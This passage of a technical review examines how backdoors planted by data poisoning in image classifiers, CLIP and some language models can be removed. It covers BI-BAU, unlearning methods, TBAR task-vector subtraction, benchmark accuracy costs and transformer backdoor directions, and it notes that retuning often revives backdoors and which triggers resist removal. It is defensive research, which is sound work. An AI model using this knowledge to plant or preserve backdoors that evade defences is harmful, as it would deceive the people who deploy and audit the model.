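A repair can exactly reverse the backdoor without affecting the main task only when the two tasks are at right angles. Suppose each task has a single direction of length 1 and the angle between them is α. A repair that goes straight back along the backdoor direction also moves by cos α along the main task's direction. A repair perpendicular to the main task's direction avoids this, but it needs a length of 1 ÷ sin α to cancel the same amount of backdoor.

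| Angle between the tasks | Main-task movement if the repair goes straight back | Shortest repair that avoids the main task |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 78.8° (patch) | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 61.0° (reflection) | 0.48 | 1.14 |
| 43.0° (composite) | 0.73 | 1.47 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 5.76 |

Zhang and colleagues measured the angles for the three triggers in 2024. By these figures, even the composite trigger needs a repair only about 50% longer. The conflict can be worse than that in practice, because a real main task has a different gradient for every clean image and the repair has to avoid all of them at once. If the backdoor direction is a combination of those gradients, no repair can cancel it without affecting at least one clean image, even if the angle between the averages is large. A longer repair is also more likely to leave the region where the straight-line approximation holds.

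### How BI-BAU looks for a compromise

Zhu and colleagues turned their condition into a defence called Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), a form of adversarial unlearning like I-BAU and SAU. Ideally, the altered images it generates should fool the backdoored model but not the clean one. The inversion is "blind" because the defender doesn't have the clean model. BI-BAU uses the model under repair as a stand-in, and improves the model and the altered images together.

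In the inner step, the defender starts with a clean image and changes its pixels by at most 25 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search has three aims:

1. The original backdoored model should give the altered image the target label. If the defender doesn't know the target, any wrong label will do.
2. The model under repair should still see the image's ordinary content. Its output should therefore be close to the true label and to what the backdoored model gave for the unaltered image.
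3. The change in the image's final features should point in the backdoor direction, which the method estimates from the difference between the two models' last layers.

A setting k, between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off in the third aim. At k = 1, the feature change is at right angles to the image's clean features. At k = 0, it fully follows the backdoor features, which harms the clean ones.

In the outer step, the defender trains the model to minimise

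(loss on clean images) + (loss on altered images with correct labels) + γ₁ ÷ (1 + D_altered) + γ₂ × D_clean

Both D terms measure how far the weights have moved from their backdoored values. D_clean counts changes more heavily in weights that matter for clean images, so the last term discourages changing them. D_altered does the same for weights that matter for the altered images, but it is in the denominator, so the third term rewards changing them. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between the terms.

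Zhu and colleagues tested the two groups of terms separately on four backdoors, with these average results:

| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 65.7% |
| With only the terms that protect the main task | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| With only the terms that target the backdoor | 80.8% | 6.8% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 5.5% |

The protective terms raised accuracy by 2 points but let more of the backdoor return. The terms aimed at the backdoor let less of it return but lowered accuracy by about 4 points, a trade-off that the geometry predicts.

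### BI-BAU after retuning

The main tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten backdoors. The table shows the version that isn't given the target class, which did better on average here. The last two columns give the ASR after retuning for two other repairs.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after BI-BAU | ASR after BI-BAU | BI-BAU, retuned | True trigger, retuned | PAM, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
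| Patch | 90.0%, 83.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 58.1% |
| Blend | 91.0%, 86.8% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| Warp | 89.5%, 86.1% | 1.3% | 12.8% | 0.1% | 19.4% |
| Reflection | 91.3%, 86.4% | 1.4% | 11.6% | 70.8% | 82.5% |
| Different patch for each image | 92.0%, 86.3% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Different noise for each image | 88.2%, 83.7% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 26.1% | 1.9% |
| Sinusoidal (SIG) | 88.8%, 82.3% | 0.5% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 69.6% |
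| Narcissus | 91.2%, 83.3% | 9.9% | 20.9% | 2.6% | 72.7% |
| Adap-Blend | 90.6%, 82.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 90.7%, 80.5% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| Average | 90.3%, 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 45.2% |

Zhu and colleagues describe reflection, sinusoidal and Narcissus as low-orthogonality attacks, though this is doubtful for the sinusoidal trigger, whose angle was about the same as the blend trigger's. After retuning, the attack success rates for all three stayed between 12% and 34% with BI-BAU, but returned to 88% or more with SAU, the strongest earlier form of adversarial unlearning in these tests.

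For most backdoors, BI-BAU, which uses an estimated trigger, does clearly worse than repair with the true trigger, although Zhu and colleagues conclude from the overall averages that it is nearly as good. The true-trigger average comes almost entirely from two backdoors, reflection and noise. On the other eight, true-trigger repair averages 0.4% and BI-BAU averages 13.3%. BI-BAU does better on the reflection backdoor, which returned quickly even after training against the attacker's own trigger.

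The researchers also chose BI-BAU's settings according to the attack. They set k to 0.8 for most attacks, 0.4 for reflection, and 0.2 for the sinusoidal, Narcissus and two adaptive attacks. For the hard attacks, they raised the learning rate fivefold and made the protection of clean weights a hundred times weaker. A defender who didn't know which attack they faced couldn't choose these settings, and lower values of k reduce accuracy.

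Results varied across other networks and datasets. The average attack success rate after retuning was 4.7% for VGG19 on traffic signs, 19.3% for a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and 31.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The success rate of the plain patch returned to 55.0% on the vision transformer, and that of the sinusoidal trigger returned to 96.7% on Tiny ImageNet.

The clearest test of entanglement came from two backdoors that Zhu and colleagues designed to resist their own method, BI-BAU. They trained the network to give triggered images features close to those of ordinary images in the target class. BI-BAU still removed these backdoors, with an average ASR of 7.7% after retuning, but clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 74.8%. The entanglement showed up as damage to the main task, which ASR does not measure.

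The two laboratories got different results for some of the older defences. After ANP, retuning brought the patch attack's success rate back to 100% in Min, Qin and colleagues' tests but only to 3.6% in Zhu and colleagues', both with ResNet-18 and 10% poisoning. With PAM, the rates were 1.5% and 58.1%, respectively. The retuning sets may differ. Zhu and colleagues report using 0.02% of the training data, or ten images, for the clean part, while Min, Qin and colleagues used 2%. Unless the 0.02% figure is a misprint, triggered images made up a far larger share of the retuning set in Zhu and colleagues' newer test.

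### A surviving backdoor or a nearby solution?

The path experiments suggest that the repaired weights may lie close to weights that contain the backdoor. This closeness alone could explain fast relearning, even if the network kept no working link between trigger and target.

The never-poisoned control was trained on the same images for the same five epochs and mostly stayed clean, so the retuning set cannot have created the backdoor by itself. Something in the repaired model's history also contributed. Whichever explanation is right, a repaired model can be much riskier to fine-tune than a clean one.

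The control can't show whether the poisoning or the defence is responsible, because the repaired model went through both and the control went through neither. Pruning or fine-tuning might make any network learn a shortcut faster. Researchers could test this by putting a never-poisoned twin through the same defence and then retuning it. Xu and colleagues ran twins through defences to measure lost accuracy, and their results show how strict the control has to be. Ten blended images in the training data were enough to give a twin an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for a model that had never seen the trigger.

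The models repaired using PAM or the true trigger offer some evidence that the defence is not to blame, since they were also fine-tuned and often resisted retuning. But both repairs train the network on triggered images, real or reconstructed, with correct labels, which may teach it to ignore the trigger rather than forget it. In the blend test, the true-trigger model ended with an attack success rate of 4.9%, below the never-poisoned model's 8.1%.

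A model that relearns more slowly than a clean model therefore also differs from one with the backdoor completely removed. *UNO* (2025) reports differences in both directions in image generators. Compared with a model retrained without the forgotten class, every unlearned model recovered less of that class on handwritten digits and more on photographs of faces.

Two models with matching outputs can also learn the same skill at different speeds. Lee, Foote and colleagues found this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which tested small language models on an ordinary skill instead of a backdoor. They trained a model that had learned English and Korean to copy the outputs of one that had seen only English, until the two were almost indistinguishable on both languages. When they then trained both on Korean text, the model that had previously learned Korean improved much faster. A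 randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

This result cannot occur under the straight-line approximation behind Zhu and colleagues' definition, where the speed of learning depends only on the residuals and the overlaps between gradients. Two models with the same outputs would share both. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the gradients must have differed, presumably because the copied model still had features that suited Korean. Similarly, a repaired image classifier could satisfy the definition of complete unlearning and still keep useful trigger features.

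*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) looked for such features directly by comparing activations in repaired models with those in backdoored and clean ones, and concluded that the backdoors were lying dormant. Zhu and colleagues applied a rescaled version of this measure, on which a clean model scores about 0.12 and the backdoored model about 0.88. The score evidently doesn't reliably predict how quickly a model will relearn a backdoor. For the patch attack, it was 0.62 after ANP and 0.17 after SAU, which suggests that SAU removed far more of the backdoor, but in their retuning test the attack success rate returned to 3.6% after ANP and 96.9% after SAU.

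A stricter control could separate the remaining possibilities. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found that, in every run, a model relearned a forgotten answer to a question faster than it learned one it had never known. To check whether practice with the question explained the advantage, the researchers also trained the model on a wrong answer to the same question, and found no benefit. The equivalent control for a backdoor would be to poison a second network with the same trigger but a different target label, repair it, and then retune it towards the original attacker's label. If it learned that label as quickly as the original network did after repair, the repair had left the trigger detector intact. If only the original network learned it quickly, the link from the trigger to that label had survived too.

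## Can a backdoor be removed cleanly once the trigger is known?

Some defenders know more about the attack than they could learn from a clean dataset. A company that trained its own model may find the poisoned examples in its data, or an investigator may work out what the trigger looks like. Poisoned images usually contain the trigger, so either discovery can lead to the other, but the two allow different repairs. A defender who has a list of poisoned examples can try to cancel their effect on the weights, while one who knows the trigger can also add it to new images, use them to measure the attack success rate (ASR), and stop when the repair has worked.

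Fine-tuning on correctly labeled inputs that contain the true trigger removed most backdoors in the retuning experiments. Unlearning from a list of poisoned examples has been much less reliable.

### Methods for unlearning known examples

The forget set is the examples to unlearn, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. The simplest method continues training on the retain set with the aim of erasing the poison's effect. Noisy gradient descent does the same but adds random noise to every step. Two other methods use less compute and change only the last few layers. One continues training those layers, and the other resets them to random values and trains them again.

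Gradient ascent uses the forget set itself. It reverses ordinary training, so that each step raises the loss on the poisoned examples:

new weights = old weights + η × (gradient of the loss on the forget set)

NegGrad+ combines the two approaches by minimising

β × (loss on the retain set) − (1 − β) × (loss on the forget set)

The minus sign works as it does in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to differ from them on the forget set. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) estimates how much each weight matters to each set, then shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set, all without training.

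### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example and up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they tested GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million parameters, on film reviews.

Only one of the study's four attacks was a backdoor with a trigger. This attack flipped the labels of the 355 training reviews, out of 25,000, that contained the word "Disney", so that GPT-2 would misjudge other reviews containing it. None of the six methods tested against the backdoor removed it. Resetting the model's last layers reduced its accuracy to zero.

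The other attacks had no trigger. One made the network misclassify particular test images, and another lowered its accuracy on all images. In the third, the researchers added random noise to 750 training images and later checked whether the network's gradients still correlated with that noise. They set the check to flag 1% of noise patterns the network had never seen. After perfect unlearning, the check should also flag only 1% of the patterns used in training.

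| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Noise patterns flagged | Accuracy after noise poison | Accuracy after accuracy-lowering poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 2.8% | not given | 81.7% |
| Continued training | 2.8% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Last layers, continued training | 2.7% | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Last layers, reset | 2.6% | 88.8% | 49.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% | 10.0% |
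| Retraining without the poison | 1.0% | 89.9% | 89.2% |

Continued training repaired most of the damage from the accuracy-lowering poison but did not remove the noise. Gradient ascent removed more of the noise but ruined the network. Noisy gradient descent was best at removing the noise, with 1.5% of patterns flagged and an accuracy of 87.3%, but it reduced accuracy on GPT-2 by about 10 points.

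These results show that no method works against every kind of poison. They are weaker evidence about backdoors, because the only trigger was one word in one small language model, and only 58 test reviews contained it. Other researchers had partly removed the *BadNets* patch with SSD, even without a full list of the poisoned images. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that SSD failed in their tests because their attacks were more adversarial. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* also had considerable success with a small sample of poisoned images, although it unlearned them during the original training and was not limited to a tenth of the compute.

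Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, included a backdoor planted with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and found that success varied significantly with the type of attack and its settings. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* describes a backdoor for image generators that existing methods could not fully unlearn, even when given the poisoned samples.

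Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that even retraining fails if the list of poisoned examples is incomplete, because the missed examples put the backdoor back. Their modified version of SSD is designed for this case and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

### Why a complete list may not be enough

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing its effect takes more steps than the compute limit allows. They tested this with a simple classifier trained on features from a ResNet-18. Removing 384 poisoned images changed the classifier's weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones did.

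Their other explanation, which underlies the persistence theorems, is that clean training does not move the weights in the directions that the poison did. In a linear model trained on simulated data, the clean gradients were almost at right angles to the change that would have removed the poison. This was not true of the change that would have removed a set of random clean examples, which the researchers chose so that removing them would move the weights equally far.

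This explains why methods that train only on the retain set fail, but not why gradient ascent and NegGrad+ do. Both use gradients from the poisoned examples, which do point along the backdoor. Gradient ascent has a different weakness, which is that it has no built-in stopping point.

In the two-weight model from earlier, suppose the poisoned example (0, 1) had a target of 5 and training ended with the second weight at 4.9. With squared loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient ascent increases the weight's distance from 5 by 10%. After about 41 steps, the weight reaches zero and the backdoor is gone. Seven steps later, the weight is at −4.7 and the trigger has a strong effect in the opposite direction. If training had ended at 5.1, gradient ascent would have made the backdoor stronger. Cross-entropy avoids that last problem, because raising it always makes the attacker's label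 less likely, but it also doesn't indicate when to stop.

### When the order of training matters

The example also shows how gradient ascent can move two nearly identical models far apart. The starting weights of 4.9 and 5.1 differ by 0.2, but after 48 steps they differ by 19.4. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this result in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*.

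Retrain equivalence means that the unlearned model's predictions differ from those of a model retrained without the forget set by no more than a small tolerance, on average. Yu and colleagues consider two linear models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. After enough steps, t, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

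C × (1 + ρ)^(2t)

C depends on how far apart the models were at the start, and ρ is a positive number that depends on the forget set and the learning rate. Two models that are far apart cannot both be close to the single retrained model. So a method that uses only forget-set gradients and does not account for the order of training cannot achieve retrain equivalence for every model.

They found the same effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages, on instructions, invented facts, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They placed the refusals first, second, third or last, then applied unlearning to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last. In some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by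 more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

In Yu and colleagues' study of ordinary refusals, unlearning was slowest right after learning in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The study didn't test triggers, but if backdoors behave the same way, one that an attacker adds just before releasing a model would be especially slow to unlearn.

The theorem also leaves the defender several options. It does not cover methods that also train on retained data, such as NegGrad+, SCRUB or fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. It applies to models trained in stages, whereas the ResNet-18 networks in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests were trained on clean and poisoned images together. A defender can also remove a backdoor without matching a retrained model in every other respect. Exact matching is difficult even when nobody has poisoned the data. *The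 Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of forgotten examples more often than retrained models did.

### Subtracting the backdoor

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero et al., 2025) reports much better results when the defender knows the trigger. Its experiments mainly use CLIP, a large pretrained OpenAI model that matches images to text. CLIP labels a photograph by comparing the image's representation with those of phrases such as "a photo of a banana".

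Their method uses task vectors. A task vector is the change in a model's weights when it learns a task:

task vector = (weights after fine-tuning on the task) − (weights before)

Adding the vector to the original model gives it the skill, and subtracting the vector from a model that has the skill can remove the skill. This works cleanly only if each task's vector has little effect on other tasks, a property called weight disentanglement.

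To measure it, take a pretrained model and two task vectors, one for clean images and one for triggered images. The disentanglement error is

(share of clean images that get different labels from the model with only the clean vector and the model with both) + (share of triggered images that get different labels from the model with only the trigger vector and the model with both)

An error of zero means that each vector could be added or removed without changing any label on the other task's images. The two vectors need not be at right angles. In the two-weight model, let the pretrained weights be (0, 0), the clean vector (1, 0) and the trigger vector (0, 5). The trigger (0.6, 0.8) scores 4 with the trigger vector alone and 4.6 with both. The tasks overlap, since the clean vector adds 0.6 to the trigger's score, but if any score above 2 gives the target label, the error is still zero.

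The repair, TBAR, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the backdoored model on a small set of triggered images with the attacker's label, which reinforces the backdoor.
2. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get an estimate of the trigger vector.
3. Subtract α times this vector from the backdoored model. Try several values of α on a validation set and keep the best.

On CLIP, one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced clean accuracy. TBAR avoids this problem in part because it fixes the direction of the weight change in advance and leaves only the distance to be chosen, whereas gradient ascent recalculates its direction as the model deteriorates.

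### How cleanly TBAR works

For the main test, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, which is a vision transformer, with 3% of the training images poisoned. They used the datasets CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and SUN397, the last of which contains photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The defender had 2,000 images containing the trigger. The results are averages over four runs.

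| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy, before and after | ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, patch | 74.4%, 70.7% | 91.4%, 1.3% | 95% |
| SUN397, blend | 74.7%, 73.4% | 99.9%, 0.0% | 98% |
| SUN397, warp | 74.7%, 73.3% | 99.6%, 0.0% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 88.8%, 85.6% | 100.0%, 0.0% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, blend | 88.7%, 85.2% | 100.0%, 0.2% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, warp | 88.7%, 87.6% | 99.7%, 0.0% | 99% |
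| ImageNet-1K, patch | 67.2%, 63.9% | 93.6%, 2.0% | 95% |
| ImageNet-1K, blend | 67.5%, 66.1% | 99.9%, 0.0% | 98% |
| ImageNet-1K, warp | 67.6%, 65.8% | 99.9%, 0.0% | 97% |

The last column makes the repair look slightly better than it is, because CLIP could already do much of the main task before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on ImageNet-1K started at 59.6%. Fine-tuning with the patch added 7.7 points, and the repair then removed 3.4 of them, or 44% of the gain. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning added 26 points and the repair removed 12% of them.

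Abdelraheem and colleagues also mapped the disentanglement error for different strengths of the two vectors and found a large region where it was low. They defined the clean vector as what remained of the fine-tuning change after subtracting the trigger vector. At full strength, the clean half of the error therefore just compares the repaired model with the backdoored one on clean images, which the accuracy figures already roughly cover. The triggered half is more informative because it is low only if adding the trigger vector alone installs the backdoor in the original CLIP, which was not trained on the poisoned data.

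### One vector for several models

A trigger vector from one model can also repair another. The researchers extracted vectors from models trained on ImageNet-1K and subtracted them from models trained on CIFAR-100 and SUN397. The CIFAR-100 models had the same trigger and target label, and their attack success rate (ASR) fell below 0.6% for all three triggers. The SUN397 models had the same trigger but a different target, and their ASR fell to 1.0% for the patch, 1.7% for the warp and 5.1% for the blend. The blend repair also reduced accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

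The SUN397 result suggests that the vector acts mostly on how the model responds to the trigger and less on the link to a particular label. But all these models came from the same pretrained CLIP, so their neurons were in corresponding positions. Peng and colleagues' experiments with shuffled neurons suggest that the same vector would be of little use for a model trained from a different starting point.

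### Image captions and a larger model

In a harder test, Abdelraheem and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP on 500,000 captioned images. They added a trigger to 1,500 of the images and gave those images captions about bananas. They also tested a fourth trigger, BadCLIP, a patch optimised to attack CLIP. The table shows accuracy and ASR on ImageNet-1K for ViT-L/14, a larger version of the model. The CleanCLIP defence fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean captioned images, whereas TBAR and gradient ascent used 1,500 triggered ones.

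| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | Gradient ascent | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 74.9%, 99.9% | 69.0%, 1.4% | 74.1%, 0.0% | 74.2%, 0.1% |
| Blend | 74.8%, 99.9% | 69.3%, 0.3% | 73.4%, 0.0% | 74.3%, 0.2% |
| Warp | 74.8%, 99.8% | 70.6%, 0.1% | 73.2%, 0.0% | 74.1%, 0.2% |
| BadCLIP | 74.8%, 100.0% | 70.6%, 73.6% | 73.2%, 0.0% | 72.7%, 0.1% |

TBAR also preserved performance outside the test set. After a blend attack on the smaller model, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 64.7%. It fell to 52.3% after CleanCLIP but was 64.9% after TBAR.

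### When the defender has to reconstruct the trigger

Abdelraheem and colleagues tested whether TBAR could work without the true trigger by combining it with DECREE, a trigger-reconstruction method for encoders. DECREE searches for a small pattern that gives all images similar representations. The defender adds this pattern to clean images, checks which label the model gives them, and uses the results as the triggered set.

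The true trigger often still worked after the reconstructed one had stopped working, as in the three-weight example of a partial repair. The researchers therefore kept increasing α for about ten more steps, stopping early if clean accuracy fell below a set limit. On the smaller CLIP, this brought the ASR below 1% for the patch, blend and warp, while accuracy fell from about 61.5% before the repair to between 55.6% and 60.3%. On the larger model, the ASR was 1.2% for the blend and zero for the warp, but 15.3% for the patch.

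This version failed against BadCLIP because DECREE does not detect it. It nearly failed against the sinusoidal trigger too. The reconstructed pattern made the backdoored model predict "television" instead of "banana", and it had the same effect on the original CLIP, so the search had found a natural trigger. The researchers identified the true target as the class whose score differed most between the two models. TBAR then reduced the ASR from 99.0% to 5.4%, but accuracy also fell from 61.4% to 55.4%. Identifying the target this way requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender may not have.

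### Does this contradict the evidence of entanglement?

Abdelraheem and colleagues conclude that backdoors in CLIP are separable from the main task, while Li, Pang and colleagues found them entangled in contrastive encoders. The two groups measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict, even though CLIP's pretraining is also contrastive. The entanglement ratio describes the representations, whereas TBAR tests what happens when the weights change.

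A backdoor can place triggered images close to real images of the target class without relying on the same weights. For CLIP to label a triggered photo of a dog as a banana, the photo's representation has to be close to that of the phrase about bananas, and it may well be close to those of real banana photos too. This closeness doesn't show that the same weights produced the representations of both kinds of photo, and subtracting the trigger vector could move the dog's representation back without moving those of the bananas.

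The attacks also poisoned the models at different stages of training. Li and colleagues' encoders learned the trigger and the ordinary features together, from unlabeled images. In the CLIP experiments, the model had already learned the ordinary features when the attack began, and the attacker could attach any label or caption to the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues also tested a vision transformer that was backdoored after self-supervised pretraining with DINO, and TBAR reduced the attack success rate to about 0.1% or less for three triggers. Self-supervised pretraining alone therefore doesn't make a later backdoor inseparable from the ordinary features.

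Backdoors may also be easier to remove cleanly from larger models. TBAR generally lost less accuracy on the larger CLIP than on the smaller one, and earlier research on task vectors found that disentanglement increases with scale. Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that scale also explains why gradient ascent worked on CLIP after failing in Pawelczyk and colleagues' smaller models. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Pawelczyk and colleagues' image attacks had no triggers. A fair test would need the same trigger in models of several sizes, including small ones trained from scratch.

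The choice of triggers is probably the most important difference. The patch, blend and warp all add something foreign to the image, and they were among the easier triggers to remove in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Abdelraheem and colleagues did not test the composite or reflection triggers, which were the hardest to remove in those tests, or a backdoor limited to one source class. BadCLIP comes closest to a trigger made of ordinary features, because its designers optimised the patch using real images of the target class. TBAR removed it, but with a larger loss of accuracy. On the larger CLIP, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for BadCLIP and by 0.5 to 0.7 points for the other three. On the smaller one, it fell by 4.8 points for BadCLIP and by 0.9 to 2.4 for the others. The loss was much larger still for the backdoors that Zhu and colleagues deliberately tied to the target class's features.

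Abdelraheem and colleagues also did not run the retuning test, so their results meet only the weakest of the three standards of removal. Retuning would probably be a hard test for TBAR because it resembles TBAR's first step and would likely push the weights back in much the same direction that TBAR subtracted.

Applying TBAR to a composite trigger, or to one of Li and colleagues' encoders, would test this disagreement directly. If accuracy held up, even backdoors that share the main task's features would have separate weight directions. If accuracy collapsed, backdoors would be separable only when a foreign trigger is added to a model that has already learned its main features.

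## How much normal accuracy do defences preserve across architectures and datasets?

On small convolutional networks, most defences lower clean accuracy by between zero and six percentage points. The loss can be far larger on datasets with many classes, and results from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for vision transformers. Many defences also lower the accuracy of models that have no backdoor, so the published loss is not due only to removing one.

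### How BackdoorBench scores a defence

In their main comparison, Wu and colleagues tested 16 of BackdoorBench's 32 defences against 12 of its 20 attacks, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They used four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet). The four networks were two older convolutional networks (PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19), a newer one (ConvNeXt-tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly passes information between them.

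A full grid would contain 15,360 combinations, but the published total is 11,492. Some defences depend on parts that not every network has, which may explain some of the gaps. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), for example, uses batch normalisation, a rescaling step that vision transformers normally lack. The benchmark also omits the composite trigger, one of the two hardest to remove in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

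BackdoorBench combines attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy in a defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

The rating is based on the fall in attack success rate (ASR) minus the fall in accuracy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Fine-pruning cut the patched aeroplane network's ASR from 100% to 0.98% and its accuracy from 93.65% to 91.37%, for a rating of 0.98. A repair that made the same network label every image "truck" would leave it useless but still score 0.58, more than a defence that changes nothing.

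At a 5% poisoning rate on PreAct-ResNet18, Wu and colleagues found that most defences weakened the backdoors without a large fall in clean accuracy. Most defences were rated well against the patch trigger, but ratings against the blend trigger were low on all four datasets. Most defences were also rated much lower on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets.

### Larger datasets

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, went further by including ImageNet-1K as well as MNIST and CIFAR-100. They tested ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16, and also ran each defence on models trained without poisoned data. The table shows clean accuracy for four of the defences, averaged over the networks and attacks.

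| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | ImageNet-1K, no poison | ImageNet-1K, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | not given | 69.4% | not given |
| Attention distillation (NAD) | 68.3% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 39.6% | 38.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | 79.9% | 53.1% | 69.7% | 0.1% |
| MetaSift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 70.9% | 71.1% |

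NAD gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. MetaSift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset. It kept accuracy high there and reduced the ASR to 1% or less on every network, but it ruined the CIFAR-100 models. MetaSift searches for clean examples in the training data before training begins, rather than repairing a finished model.

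Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are. A defender who tuned NAD for ImageNet-1K would surely do better than random guessing. When Abdelraheem and colleagues knew the trigger, they removed backdoors from CLIP and kept at least 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet-1K. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports a defence that does not need the trigger and lowers the ASR on ImageNet with little or no loss of accuracy. The collapse in the table therefore seems to come from the defences tested there and their settings, not from a property of large datasets that makes backdoors impossible to remove without losing accuracy.

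### Vision transformers

Abad and colleagues found that many defences did worst on ViT-B/16 with CIFAR-100. One method, which traps the backdoor in one part of the network and then replaces that part, reduced the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to about 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, many defences kept accuracy high on the convolutional networks but lowered it considerably on the transformer.

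Pruning is hard to transfer because it assumes that the backdoor occupies particular neurons. In a transformer, a feature can be a direction that combines many neurons, so deleting single neurons may remove parts of several features at once. *PASTA* (2026) reports a result of this kind for an attack designed for transformers. Applying ANP to the fully connected layers of a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy and ASR together. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) instead prunes dimensions of each block's representation, but describes its tests of three attacks on traffic signs as preliminary.

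A backdoor in a transformer can still be easy to separate once someone knows where it is. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, used the true trigger to find one direction per model. They subtracted the representation of each clean image from that of its triggered version and averaged the differences. Scaled to length 1, this average is the direction r. They then changed every weight matrix W that writes to the transformer's main stream of activations:

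new W = W − r × rᵀ × W

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output along r, so the edited layers can no longer write in that direction. The researchers applied this edit to 33 ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, all with an ASR of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Models | ASR, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6%, 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
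| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9%, 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0%, 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7%, 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

The ASR fell below 5% with every trigger except the blend trigger on CIFAR-100, which was the only failure. The average accuracy loss of 0.8 points suggests that ordinary defences damage transformers mostly because they cannot find the backdoor, not because the main task needs it. But the triggers were all patterns added to the image or distortions of it, and none was composed of ordinary features. The repaired models also labelled only 64.7% of triggered images correctly, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the triggers damaging the images.

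Convolutional networks and transformers are hard to compare because their training histories often differ. Researchers often train small convolutional networks on poisoned data from the start, but they usually backdoor a transformer by fine-tuning a clean pretrained one. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* argues that fine-tuning a pretrained model in this way makes the backdoor and the main task separate from the beginning. In its tests on ImageNet-1K, a 1% poisoning rate was too low to backdoor the two smaller of three transformers this way, so the researchers raised the rate to 10%. A fair comparison would give both architectures the same pretraining.

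### The amount of clean data and poison

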